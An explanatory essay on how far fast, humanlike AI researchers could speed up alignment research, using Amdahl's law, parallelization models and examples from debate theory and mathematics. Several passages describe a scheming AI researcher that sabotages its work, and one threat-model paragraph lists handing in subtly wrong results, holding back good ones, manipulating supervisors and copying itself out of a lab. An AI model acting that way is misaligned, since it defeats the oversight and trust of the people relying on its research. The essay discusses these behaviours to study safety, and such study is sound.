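# How Much of Alignment Research Could Fast, Humanlike AI Researchers Accelerate?

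## What would a fast humanlike AI researcher be, and what would it be asked to do?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and act in keeping with human values. It arises because developers don't program a modern AI system's aims directly. They train a language model on huge amounts of text, adjust it with feedback, and then have to find out what it has learned to pursue. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. In OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever warned that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so current methods will not carry over to superintelligence, meaning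 AI far beyond human ability.

Few people study alignment, and many of them hope that AI will take over part of the work. One candidate is a fast humanlike researcher, an AI that does research about as well as a skilled person, and in a broadly human way, but thinks many times faster. Its speed factor is how many times faster it thinks than a person. With a speed factor of 50, it does about a year's worth of reading, reasoning, coding and writing in a week.

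### Speed, copies and quality

Thinking faster is different from two other advantages an AI might have, running in many copies and thinking better than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the three in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his division. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and performs best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be fast.

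The fast humanlike researcher is a mild case of speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats Bostrom's more extreme example of a mind that runs at ten thousand times the speed of a brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would allow about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, and the thesis need not be cleverer than one a good student would write.

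People mistake copies for speed because both multiply the hours of thought available in a day. But the reading-group guide points out that someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. Trammell (2026) develops this into an economic argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that write the same paper have produced one paper's worth of ideas, so extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work, prevent duplication and combine the results. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell thinks physicists might have developed quantum mechanics sooner with one Einstein and one Bohr than with Einstein copied a hundred times. But a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, without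 years of training, so AI teams may prove much easier to coordinate than human ones.

Real systems would probably have both advantages, speed and numbers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research on its own, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Interviewers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. Such a company could do 900 times as much thinking in total, but a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before it would finish only 30 times as fast.

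The question is more manageable if we assume the AI thinks faster than good human researchers, but not better. We can then use the history of research to roughly estimate what such researchers would get done with decades of thinking time before a deadline. That history is of little use for predicting what a mind could do if it had ideas no person would have. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, though, so AI researchers may not stay humanlike for long.

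### What it might be made of

The most humanlike candidate is a brain emulation, a software model of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as its owner does. It would run as fast as its hardware allowed. People disagree about how detailed the model must be. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the connections between neurons plus a basic model of each neuron might be enough, or the model might also need to include the states of cell membranes and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. The physicist Richard Jones thinks only a simulation at the level of molecules would work, and that the project is therefore infeasible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, still sees a large advantage in emulation, because an emulated person might come with human values by default, whereas developers have to instil them in an AI.

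A second route is to train an AI to imitate a particular researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob. Suppose an AI learned from enough of Bob's output to keep working as Bob would, even on problems where nobody could grade the answer. If Bob is a top alignment researcher, that AI is very nearly what people want. Carlsmith considers it wide open whether imitation can work this well without a record of Bob's thoughts, and whether any real researcher has written enough for an AI to learn from.

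Language-model agents are the candidate that labs already use in quantity. These are models that read and write text and can use tools to run code, search and launch experiments. Whether they already think faster than people depends on how speed is measured. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a model generating 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second on specialised chips, roughly a thousand words, and lists ten ways to go faster. An older essay, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, takes the opposite view, estimating that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A brain could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and the essay concludes that the models of its day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. However, this compares computing capacity,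 while meeting a research deadline depends on elapsed time and on how many tokens the agent needs to produce something worth reading.

The best evidence on quality comes from inside the labs. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a ratio that reflects the number of copies running rather than their speed. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in at least once.

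By November, the performance of OpenAI's agents was plainly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that serves a finished model to its users. Few human engineers have a profile like that, so "humanlike" fits these agents only loosely.

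Choosing what to study may be a weak point too. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar in one social science, and Hall and Myers point to broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments exceeded a human expert baseline, so the weakness may not last.

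### Why alignment researchers want one

In 2022 Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed a smaller goal than fully solving alignment. People would build an AI just aligned and capable enough to do alignment research, and it would help with the rest. He called this a minimum viable product (MVP), a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Carlsmith sets a higher bar, requiring an alignment MVP to safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

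Carlsmith argues for building an alignment MVP first because it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people can build the superintelligence unaided, they can also build the MVP and use it to reach the superintelligence faster. People may also be able to build only the MVP unaided, in which case they would need its help to build the superintelligence. Carlsmith grants that both approaches may fail, either because people cannot build even the MVP or because research at the level of top experts is not enough.

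People could still check an MVP's output and step in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the later point when humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. The definition of an MVP also includes safety, while that of a fast humanlike researcher covers only ability and speed. A very able researcher might be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues its own objective, and might sabotage its assigned work.

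OpenAI started a programme based on this idea in 2023. Its Superalignment team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems step by step. The company promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. Its current target for an automated AI researcher, which it says could also do alignment research, is March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

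Some people who like the plan don't think it should replace ordinary research. A commenter replying to Leike's proposal on the Alignment Forum page *A minimal viable product for alignment* considers getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research oneself. The two overlap, because working hard on alignment directly is a good way to learn how to automate it.

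Much of the urgency comes from AI's acceleration of capabilities research. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, safe access to more capable AI speeds up safety work, which includes alignment research, judging how dangerous a system is, and restraining development when the danger is too high. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If a large amount of AI labour goes into capabilities research while alignment research still depends on a small number of humans, Carlsmith expects disaster, unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers slow down a great deal.

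Some people reject the strategy. Carlsmith describes one view that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment by themselves. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, goes further and thinks humans will need to be enhanced before they can make that progress, with a long global pause to allow for it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people think AI that builds its own successors could produce a breakthrough on alignment, while many safety experts fear that kind of AI. OpenAI wrote that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

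### The work it would do

"Alignment research" covers jobs that differ a good deal in how easily a machine could take them over. An early attempt to sort them, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), separated work that clarifies ideas such as deception and power-seeking from work that tests those ideas on real systems. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work with automation in mind.

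Cotton-Barratt uses "empirical alignment research" to mean designing and running experiments once someone has decided what the experiments should aim for. For example, an agent might test which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark. He thinks this kind of work best fits the abilities AI is now gaining, because it takes nearly the same skills as capabilities research. He therefore expects the labs' own plans to automate it, and sees little need to speed that up.

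Conceptual alignment research is work by theory and judgement on what alignment is, how to reach it and how to measure it. It is harder to automate because there is no dependable signal of progress to train on. (How far people can check such work is a large question of its own.)

Cotton-Barratt also puts the design of benchmarks and other metrics here, though he concedes that in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. He finds it easy to imagine AI automating all the rest of empirical research and leaving this part undone. Suppose a lab has a test for honesty. Agents can try a thousand training methods against it and report which one scores best. But running the test again won't settle whether a high score means the model is honest or has only learned to pass the test, because that depends on what honesty is. If AI speeds up experiments before conceptual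 work, good targets for those experiments become more valuable, and Cotton-Barratt would have people work on them now.

Direct alignment work is the effort to make one particular AI system as aligned as possible. Cotton-Barratt likens it to engineering, and empirical research to science. An AI doing this work might search training data for material that teaches bad habits, or monitor another model during training. In the most extreme case, he imagines a system that is already aligned enough to care about being aligned, and that reflects on each change to itself and accepts the ones that make it more aligned. He compares this to meditation rather than neurosurgery on oneself. The danger is that nobody can be confident the system started out aligned enough.

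How much a high speed factor helps depends on a different division, which cuts across all of these. Thought-bound work takes as long as the reading, reasoning, coding and writing it requires. The length of world-bound work depends on something outside the researcher's head, such as a training run or a study with human participants. Most projects contain both. An engineer who audits training data is doing thought-bound work until they have to retrain the model to see whether the audit helped.

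Deciding what should count as scheming is limited by how fast a researcher can think. The researcher has to ask whether an AI that hides a goal but never acts on it qualifies, look for other difficult cases, and write a definition that handles them. Someone who thinks 50 times faster would finish about 50 times sooner.

One world-bound task in OpenAI's 2023 plan was to deliberately train misaligned models and test whether the lab's detection methods catch them. If the training takes a week, a researcher with a speed factor of 50 would still have to wait the full week, which would feel like 50 weeks. More chips would let the lab train more of these models in parallel. But as Trammell notes, the steps within a single run must happen in order, and only better technology, such as faster chips, makes that run shorter.

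## How much does faster thinking shorten a research project?

The speed-up from faster thinking depends on how much of the project is spent waiting. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 90 days of reading, reasoning and coding and a 10-day training run. At a speed factor of 50, the 90 days shrink to 1.8, but the run still takes 10. The project then takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of about 8.5.

Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much sooner a program finishes when only part of it runs faster. If p is the thought-bound share of the project's duration and s is the speed factor, then:

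speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Faster thinking shortens the thinking time, p/s, but not the waiting time, 1 − p. The table gives the resulting speed-ups.

| Thought-bound share | Speed factor 10 | Speed factor 50 | Speed factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |

The speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), which is what it would be if thinking took no time at all. For the 100-day project that limit is 10, and a speed factor of 50 already gives a speed-up of about 8.5. Doubling the speed factor to 100 would save less than a day, while halving the training run would save five. For a speed factor of 50 to make a project even 25 times faster, thinking has to take up about 98% of the project's original time.

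*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applied the formula to science as a whole. If AI made 40% of the work go 90 times as fast, science would go only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the proportions of the bottlenecks don't change as AI improves. It is also easy to put the wrong number into the formula.

### Which hours count

The speed-up depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which project managers call the critical path. Suppose three engineers work at the same time, each spending 30 days writing a different part of a test suite, and the lab then needs a 10-day training run to try it out. The project lasts 40 days, of which 30 are spent thinking, so p is 75% and the speed-up is 3.8. Calculating p from the total of 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting would give 90%, and a speed-up more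 than twice as large.

Faster thinking can also change which chain is longest. If the same project includes a 20-day study with human participants that can run alongside everything else, the study adds no time for ordinary researchers, whose other work takes 40 days. Fast researchers finish everything else in 10.6 days but still have to wait for the study to end, so their project takes 20 days and the speed-up falls to 2.

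People also sleep through much of their waiting. An eight-hour job started in the evening takes up none of a person's working day, but a researcher who never sleeps waits the full eight hours. Working around the clock is still an advantage, and some estimates count it as speed. The 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes AI researchers who are 50 times faster than people, but a factor of three comes from working day and night, and some of the rest comes from better coordination.

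To find the right value of p, someone would have to list the project's steps, note which ones depend on which, and find the longest chain of dependent steps again after speeding up the thinking. A record of how researchers spend their hours will not give that value.

### Thinking instead of waiting

In practice, a fast researcher would plan the project differently from other researchers, although we have assumed the same plan so far. Thinking takes them little time compared with waiting for experiments, so it is worth thinking hard about how to avoid an experiment, shrink it or get it right the first time.

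*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the effect of AI on a research field with three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's formula includes the share and the productivity, but it cannot represent a weaker bottleneck because it treats waiting time as fixed.

The five AI researchers who spoke to the interviewers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed widely about how much waiting thought could replace. The interviewers asked how much faster a big project from their own past would have gone at the imagined company, with 30 copies of everyone and a speed factor of 30. One said it would have gone 50% faster. Another said 2 to 10 times faster, and a third said 10 times. A fourth thought that an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks,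 but possibly only two to seven days. (The fifth gave no figure.)

If researchers thought 30 times faster and nothing else changed, a project would go 50% faster if thinking took up about a third of its original time, and 10 times faster if thinking took up about 93%. Finishing eight months of work in two to seven days would be a speed-up of roughly 35 to 120 times, which is more than faster thinking alone could achieve. The researchers would also have to divide the work among copies or cut some of the experiments.

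The interviewees suggested several ways to get by with less experimentation. Fast researchers could watch every run constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also remove more bugs before starting. One interviewee counted experiments run out of confusion about the question as bugs too, and thought that avoiding them would help a great deal. Estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to a factor of five for bug-free experiments, and from 5% to a factor of ten for running experiments at the smallest useful scale. The sceptics said that competent researchers already choose their experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

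Faster thinking would shorten small experiments most, because writing their code often takes longer than running it. But some results don't carry over from small models to large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers who tested it only on small models might have dropped it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, reviewed past advances in AI algorithms and found that the biggest ones had required large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This evidence comes from capabilities research, but alignment researchers would also need large amounts of compute to study any misbehaviour that appears only in large models.

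A fast researcher could also use the time spent waiting for experiments. *Agent level parallelism* describes an emulated person who thinks 1,000 times faster than the original, and argues that waiting would slow them down less than one might expect. They could refine their theory or plan the next experiment while the current one ran. If the experiment was a computation, they could shut themselves down and let it use their hardware. They could also give the hardware to another researcher who had something more useful to think about.

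Switching to another project while an experiment runs gets more projects done in a year but doesn't finish the first one any sooner, whereas planning ahead does. During a one-day run, a researcher with a speed factor of 50 has the equivalent of 50 days to prepare for every likely result, and can start the follow-up as soon as the run ends. At best, all the thinking happens while experiments are running, and the project takes exactly as long as its experiments. The speedup then reaches the same limit of 1 / (1 − p), which only fewer or shorter experiments can raise.

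### Copies and the 25-year problem

A lab could use the same chips to run a few fast researchers or many slow ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that an AI as good as the best human researchers could run at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s, a common AI chip. Ignoring some efficiency gains from running slowly, the same chips could run 50 such researchers at human speed. Either way, the lab gets 50 years of thinking per calendar year. The two options would be equally useful if the lab could divide its research freely among the 50 researchers.

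In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a toy model in which some research can't be split among more people. He supposed that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them. Four people could work on these at the same time, but the research would still take 25 years even with 10,000 more people.

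Soares used the model to criticize researchers who advance AI capabilities for the sake of alignment work. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the research. Bringing dangerous AI two years closer is fatal, even if that lets people complete all 900 years of parallel research, because the long pieces won't be finished in time.

His model was about human researchers, and he did not ask how long a 25-year piece would take a faster mind. The figures here are not his, but come from applying Amdahl's formula to that piece. At a speed factor of 50, it takes 6 months if it is all thought, 9 months if it is 99% thought, about 3 years at 90%, and 5.4 years at 80%. Fifty copies at human speed would need 25 years in every case.

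*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that some computational problems need a long sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before, and that more parallel computation alone can't solve them.

The share of a 25-year research project spent thinking depends on why the project takes 25 years. Soares compares this work to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. In both cases, he thinks, one person had to withdraw for years and rebuild the concepts. Such work is nearly all thinking, so faster thinking should shorten it enormously.

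But Soares also believes that fields often need a new generation of researchers. People build up a subject around slightly wrong ideas, and their students learn enough of it to see the difficulty while they are still young enough to find another approach. A fast AI could work through the old approach in weeks, but a new copy might not bring a fresh perspective, since it has the same training as the old one. If the lab had to train a different model for each generation, the work would depend less on thinking speed than it seems to.

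### Do alignment researchers stack?

In a later essay, Soares argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a new researcher with the drive to lead goes off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, and he thought later arrivals hadn't sped up either of them. Assistants and other support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had tried several times to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, and had failed.

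He doesn't blame the researchers, because there are a huge number of possible approaches, few people have good enough intuition to choose among them, and each new person tends to favor a different one. But if every approach would work after 30 years of study, starting more of them wouldn't produce a solution any sooner than 30 years after the first person began.

Several readers objected that nobody knows how long an approach will take, or whether it will work at all. One proposed treating the time to success as random. If each approach takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding every month, including the first, the first success among n independent approaches pursued in parallel comes after 30/n years on average. With ten approaches, that is three years, the same as if ten people worked on one approach and made it go ten times as fast.

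That assumption is generous, because it allows someone to solve the problem in their first month. Another reader pointed out that running many attempts can help a lot even if each needs some minimum time. Suppose every approach takes 10 years of groundwork and then an average of 20 more to reach the breakthrough, or 30 in total. With 20 independent attempts, the first success comes after 11 years on average, but 200 attempts only reduce that to 10.1. A single researcher with a speed factor of 50 would need about seven months on average if all the work is thought, because speed shortens the groundwork too.

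Copies of one AI might combine their efforts better than people do. Soares thinks collaboration fails because leading researchers follow different intuitions, and copies of the same model would largely share the same ones. They could divide up a research programme without first persuading one another that it was worth pursuing.

Copies of one AI would also try fewer independent approaches because they think alike. Suppose one approach in ten can work, and nobody can tell in advance which. Ten researchers who choose independently have a 65% chance that at least one of them picks a workable approach, while ten copies that all make the same choice have a 10% chance. The lab could tell the copies to try different approaches, but somebody would first have to think of ten worth trying. Shared blind spots also make copies worse at checking each other's work. Trammell calls the lack of variety among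 today's AI copies a severe limitation. But neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and he expects developers eventually to build AI teams that are more varied than human ones.

Soares was developing a worry that predates modern language models. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that unfriendly AI probably takes fewer sequential steps to build than friendly AI (FAI, meaning AI that is safe for people) and is easier to work on in parallel. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to the post, summarizes the reasoning that safety depends more on insights that build on one another, while unsafe AI gains more from raw computing power. Faster economic growth would therefore help the builders of unsafe AI more.

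Christiano doubted that safety work is harder to parallelize than capabilities work. Yudkowsky replied that some safety problems depend on deep insights, whereas many different cobbled-together designs might produce unsafe AI. He put the odds in favour of his view at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. He conceded that this view was the main weak point of his argument, but he thought the case for safety being easier to parallelize was weaker still.

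Neither of them had a measurement to rely on, and the answer probably differs from one kind of alignment work to another. Soares says many people could work together on studying the first advanced AI if they had good tools for seeing inside it, but he expects a theory of how minds pursue goals to take a long series of insights. If he is right, a lab that adds copies without making them faster will finish studying existing systems and still lack the theory, so fast researchers would be hardest to replace in theoretical work.

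### How much parallel work research can absorb

A real AI lab would use speed and numbers together. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares two imaginary companies that have a year to work and the same total amount of compute. The ordinary one has 4,000 researchers and engineers. The automated one has 200,000, all as good as the best in the world and thinking 50 times as fast. The essay's best guess is that the automated company would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one. That is well below the 50-fold increase in thinking speed, even though the automated company also has more and better researchers.

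The argument for a figure this high starts with a third company, with only 800 middling researchers and one week but the same total compute. Most people would expect it to achieve far less than the ordinary company does in a year. The essay's guess is that the ordinary company could match the week's work in at most a tenth of that year. If removing so much labour slows progress that much, adding as much should speed it up by a similar amount, unless today's companies happen to be near the point where more labour stops helping.

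They might be near that point. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat crop, but a hundred times the usual water would barely increase the harvest. The essay argues that AI research probably doesn't work this way, because the field's compute grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so up to 2025 and remained useful. A commenter objected that researchers are short of experiments close in size to the largest current models, and that the number of these hardly grew because the largest models grew too. If so, the compute figures don't show what a large increase in labour would do. The estimate of 20 is an informed guess about capabilities research.

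Even this fairly optimistic essay places a low value on adding researchers. Its assumptions imply that a 50-fold increase in staff, from 4,000 to 200,000, is worth a factor of about 3.2 (50^0.3), roughly the same as the 3.1 (5^0.7) from a fivefold increase, from 800 to 4,000.

Trammell thinks even a formula like this overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Under it, enough extra researchers would make progress arbitrarily fast, however small the power. Standard economic models of research have the same implication, which he finds implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and will probably need to repeat the process several times.

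His model therefore limits how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit rises with better "parallelization technology", his term for the tools and methods that let people or AIs divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. In the factory, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, his example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

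Trammell built the model to study an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI makes progress faster and faster. Three outcomes are possible:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never gets in the way, and the explosion happens as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
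- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but the pace won't keep increasing.

We can't infer from past growth rates which of these to expect. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so the ceiling rarely mattered and nobody measured it. Automation could make researchers plentiful within a few years. Because AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, they will probably raise the ceiling a good deal when they first take over research. But he expects that to be a single large jump, after which improving coordination further will itself require research.

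Better coordination would not remove the need to run experiments in order, because researchers have to choose a few experiments, learn from them, and choose again. Trammell shows that they could never have enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions. Storing them all with current technology would take a structure so big that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

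His model applies less to a single mind that thinks faster. Such a mind doesn't have to divide its work or merge the results, so a low limit on parallel work barely slows it, though it still has to wait for experiments. When that limit is low, a lab with a fixed number of chips would do better to run fewer AI researchers at higher speed, as far as the hardware allows.

Trammell considers the height of the ceiling an open question that experiments could answer. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents will mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The same set-up could compare adding copies with adding speed, by having 50 agents work for one day and a single agent work for 50 days, with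 the same total compute for experiments.

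## Which alignment work waits only on thinking?

Alignment theory is limited almost entirely by how fast researchers think, so AI researchers who think 50 times faster should make it go nearly 50 times faster. The speed helps little unless the AI also does the work well. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) divided research into four categories and forecast how soon AI would take over each. He considered how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the researcher has to combine.

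| Category | Example from alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of an oversight method | Rapid improvement, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI help, no leap within 18 months |
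| Strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should work on | Probably the last kind that AI takes over |

Formalization means turning a vague worry into a precise, answerable question. Africa thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this step, and in three of the five, the team states outright that it lacks the right questions. A model can suggest twenty definitions, but he doesn't trust it to pick the one that captures the worry, so he guessed at a gain of only about 2x. He called the quantitative evidence thin and knew of no good benchmark for the skill.

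His guess is about a person working with the models of early 2026. If that person spends half their time thinking up candidate definitions and half judging them, getting candidates instantly would only double the pace. A fast humanlike researcher, by definition, judges about as well as a skilled person, so it would speed up the judging too. Neither step involves waiting for a machine to finish, so the difference between a twofold speedup and a nearly 50-fold one comes from the quality of the AI's judgement.

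### What theorists do all day

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors use AI help to judge work they could not judge alone. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, each attacking the weakest part of the other's case, until the remaining disagreement is one a person can judge. A theorist who works on debate writes rules for it, looks for ways a dishonest debater could win under them, and tries to prove that there are none. The main obstacle has been the obfuscated argument, a dishonest case that is easy to make but takes far too much work to refute.

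*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that overcome this obstacle for problems that break down into parts in a sufficiently stable way. Suppose one AI, the defender, says a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it, 66 of them, agree. If most papers do not agree, at most 49 do, so the defender is lying about at least 17 of the 66. A second AI, the critic, can check one of the 66 at random and will catch a lie about one time in four. If the defender had claimed only 50, a single lie could have reversed the majority, and the critic might have had to check all 50. The rules let the critic object to a case this fragile, and the defender then loses.

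The proof measures fragility by ρ, the "fractional block sensitivity", which is 4 in the example with 66 papers. The critic's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. Each claim may rest on further claims. If the debate goes down d levels before a person judges the last claim, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims three levels down, too many to check. With ρ = 4, one debate would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 300 debates would raise that to 99%.

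Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if the theory treats the human judge as a black box, assuming nothing about how the judge arrives at an answer. Getting this far required only thinking. AI debate was first proposed in 2018, and the eight years of thought since then would take two months at a speed factor of 50. But the next advance needs a better model of human judgement. A theorist can devise one by thinking alone, but would need a study with people to find out whether it describes them correctly.

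Other theorists think debate researchers have been proving theorems about the wrong problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the existing theory explains how to check an AI's answer but neglects how to train a model to compute the right function. It also argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in what it has learned about the world than in raw computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, probably because it has learned which kinds of problem occur in nature. Proving theorems faster could not settle this dispute, because it is about how to formalize the problem.

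Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and concepts are in any mind, also consists almost entirely of thinking. One question is whether an AI's concepts will match ours. John Wentworth and a colleague approach it through "natural latents", quantities that sum up what several observations have in common, such as the temperature of a gas. Someone can measure the temperature from either half of the container, and once they know it, studying one half tells them almost nothing more about the other. If different minds tend to settle on quantities like this, people have a better chance of understanding what an AI is thinking about. A researcher on this problem states a conjecture, tries it on small cases and looks for a proof or a counterexample. They wait at most a few minutes for a computer to search the small cases.

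Defining deception is closer to philosophy. A researcher might propose that an AI deceives someone when it says something it believes is false, and then look for counterexamples. A sales agent that quotes only true reviews can still leave a customer with a false impression. To count this as deception, the researcher has to drop the requirement that the agent believe its statement is false. Another agent may repeat a falsehood from its training data without "knowing" any better. To excuse that agent, the researcher needs an account of what it means for a neural network to believe something.

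In an essay on philosophy and alignment, Carlsmith describes this kind of work as a back-and-forth between intuitions about cases and an explicit theory, either of which may need revision. He suspects that some concepts have no objectively correct extension to unfamiliar cases, and that the 'right' extension depends on what people would accept as their own. A fast researcher could write a thousand test cases in an afternoon, but might then have to ask people about any whose verdicts it could not predict.

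A threat model is an account of how an AI system could come to do harm. For example, a scheming model that a lab has assigned to alignment research might hand in subtly wrong results, hold back good ones, manipulate its supervisors or copy itself out of the lab. A researcher can work out by thinking alone what the model would need for each of these and what evidence would rule it out. But they soon reach questions that must wait for an experiment on a particular model, such as whether it can tell which of its results nobody will check. Africa adds that most people are bad at threat modelling. He considers Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project an exception, and when someone asked Kokotajlo how he did it, his method turned out to be entirely human.

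Somebody also has to choose what to measure before agents can improve it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) could set AI agents to work on deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks for both already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as getting a model to report what it knows, where success is much harder to recognise. One of those benchmarks, MASK, tests for deception by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Someone had to think of that comparison, and designing such a test well usually takes much longer than the computing needed to try it on a few models.

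### What happened in mathematics

Mathematical research also waits on little besides thinking, and in 2026 AI transformed the field within months. In August OpenAI announced that it had solved ten problems, for under $2,000 each, where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. A month later Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists. The medallists criticised the AI companies but said that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

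On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 groups, or about one group for every eleven problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI said each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

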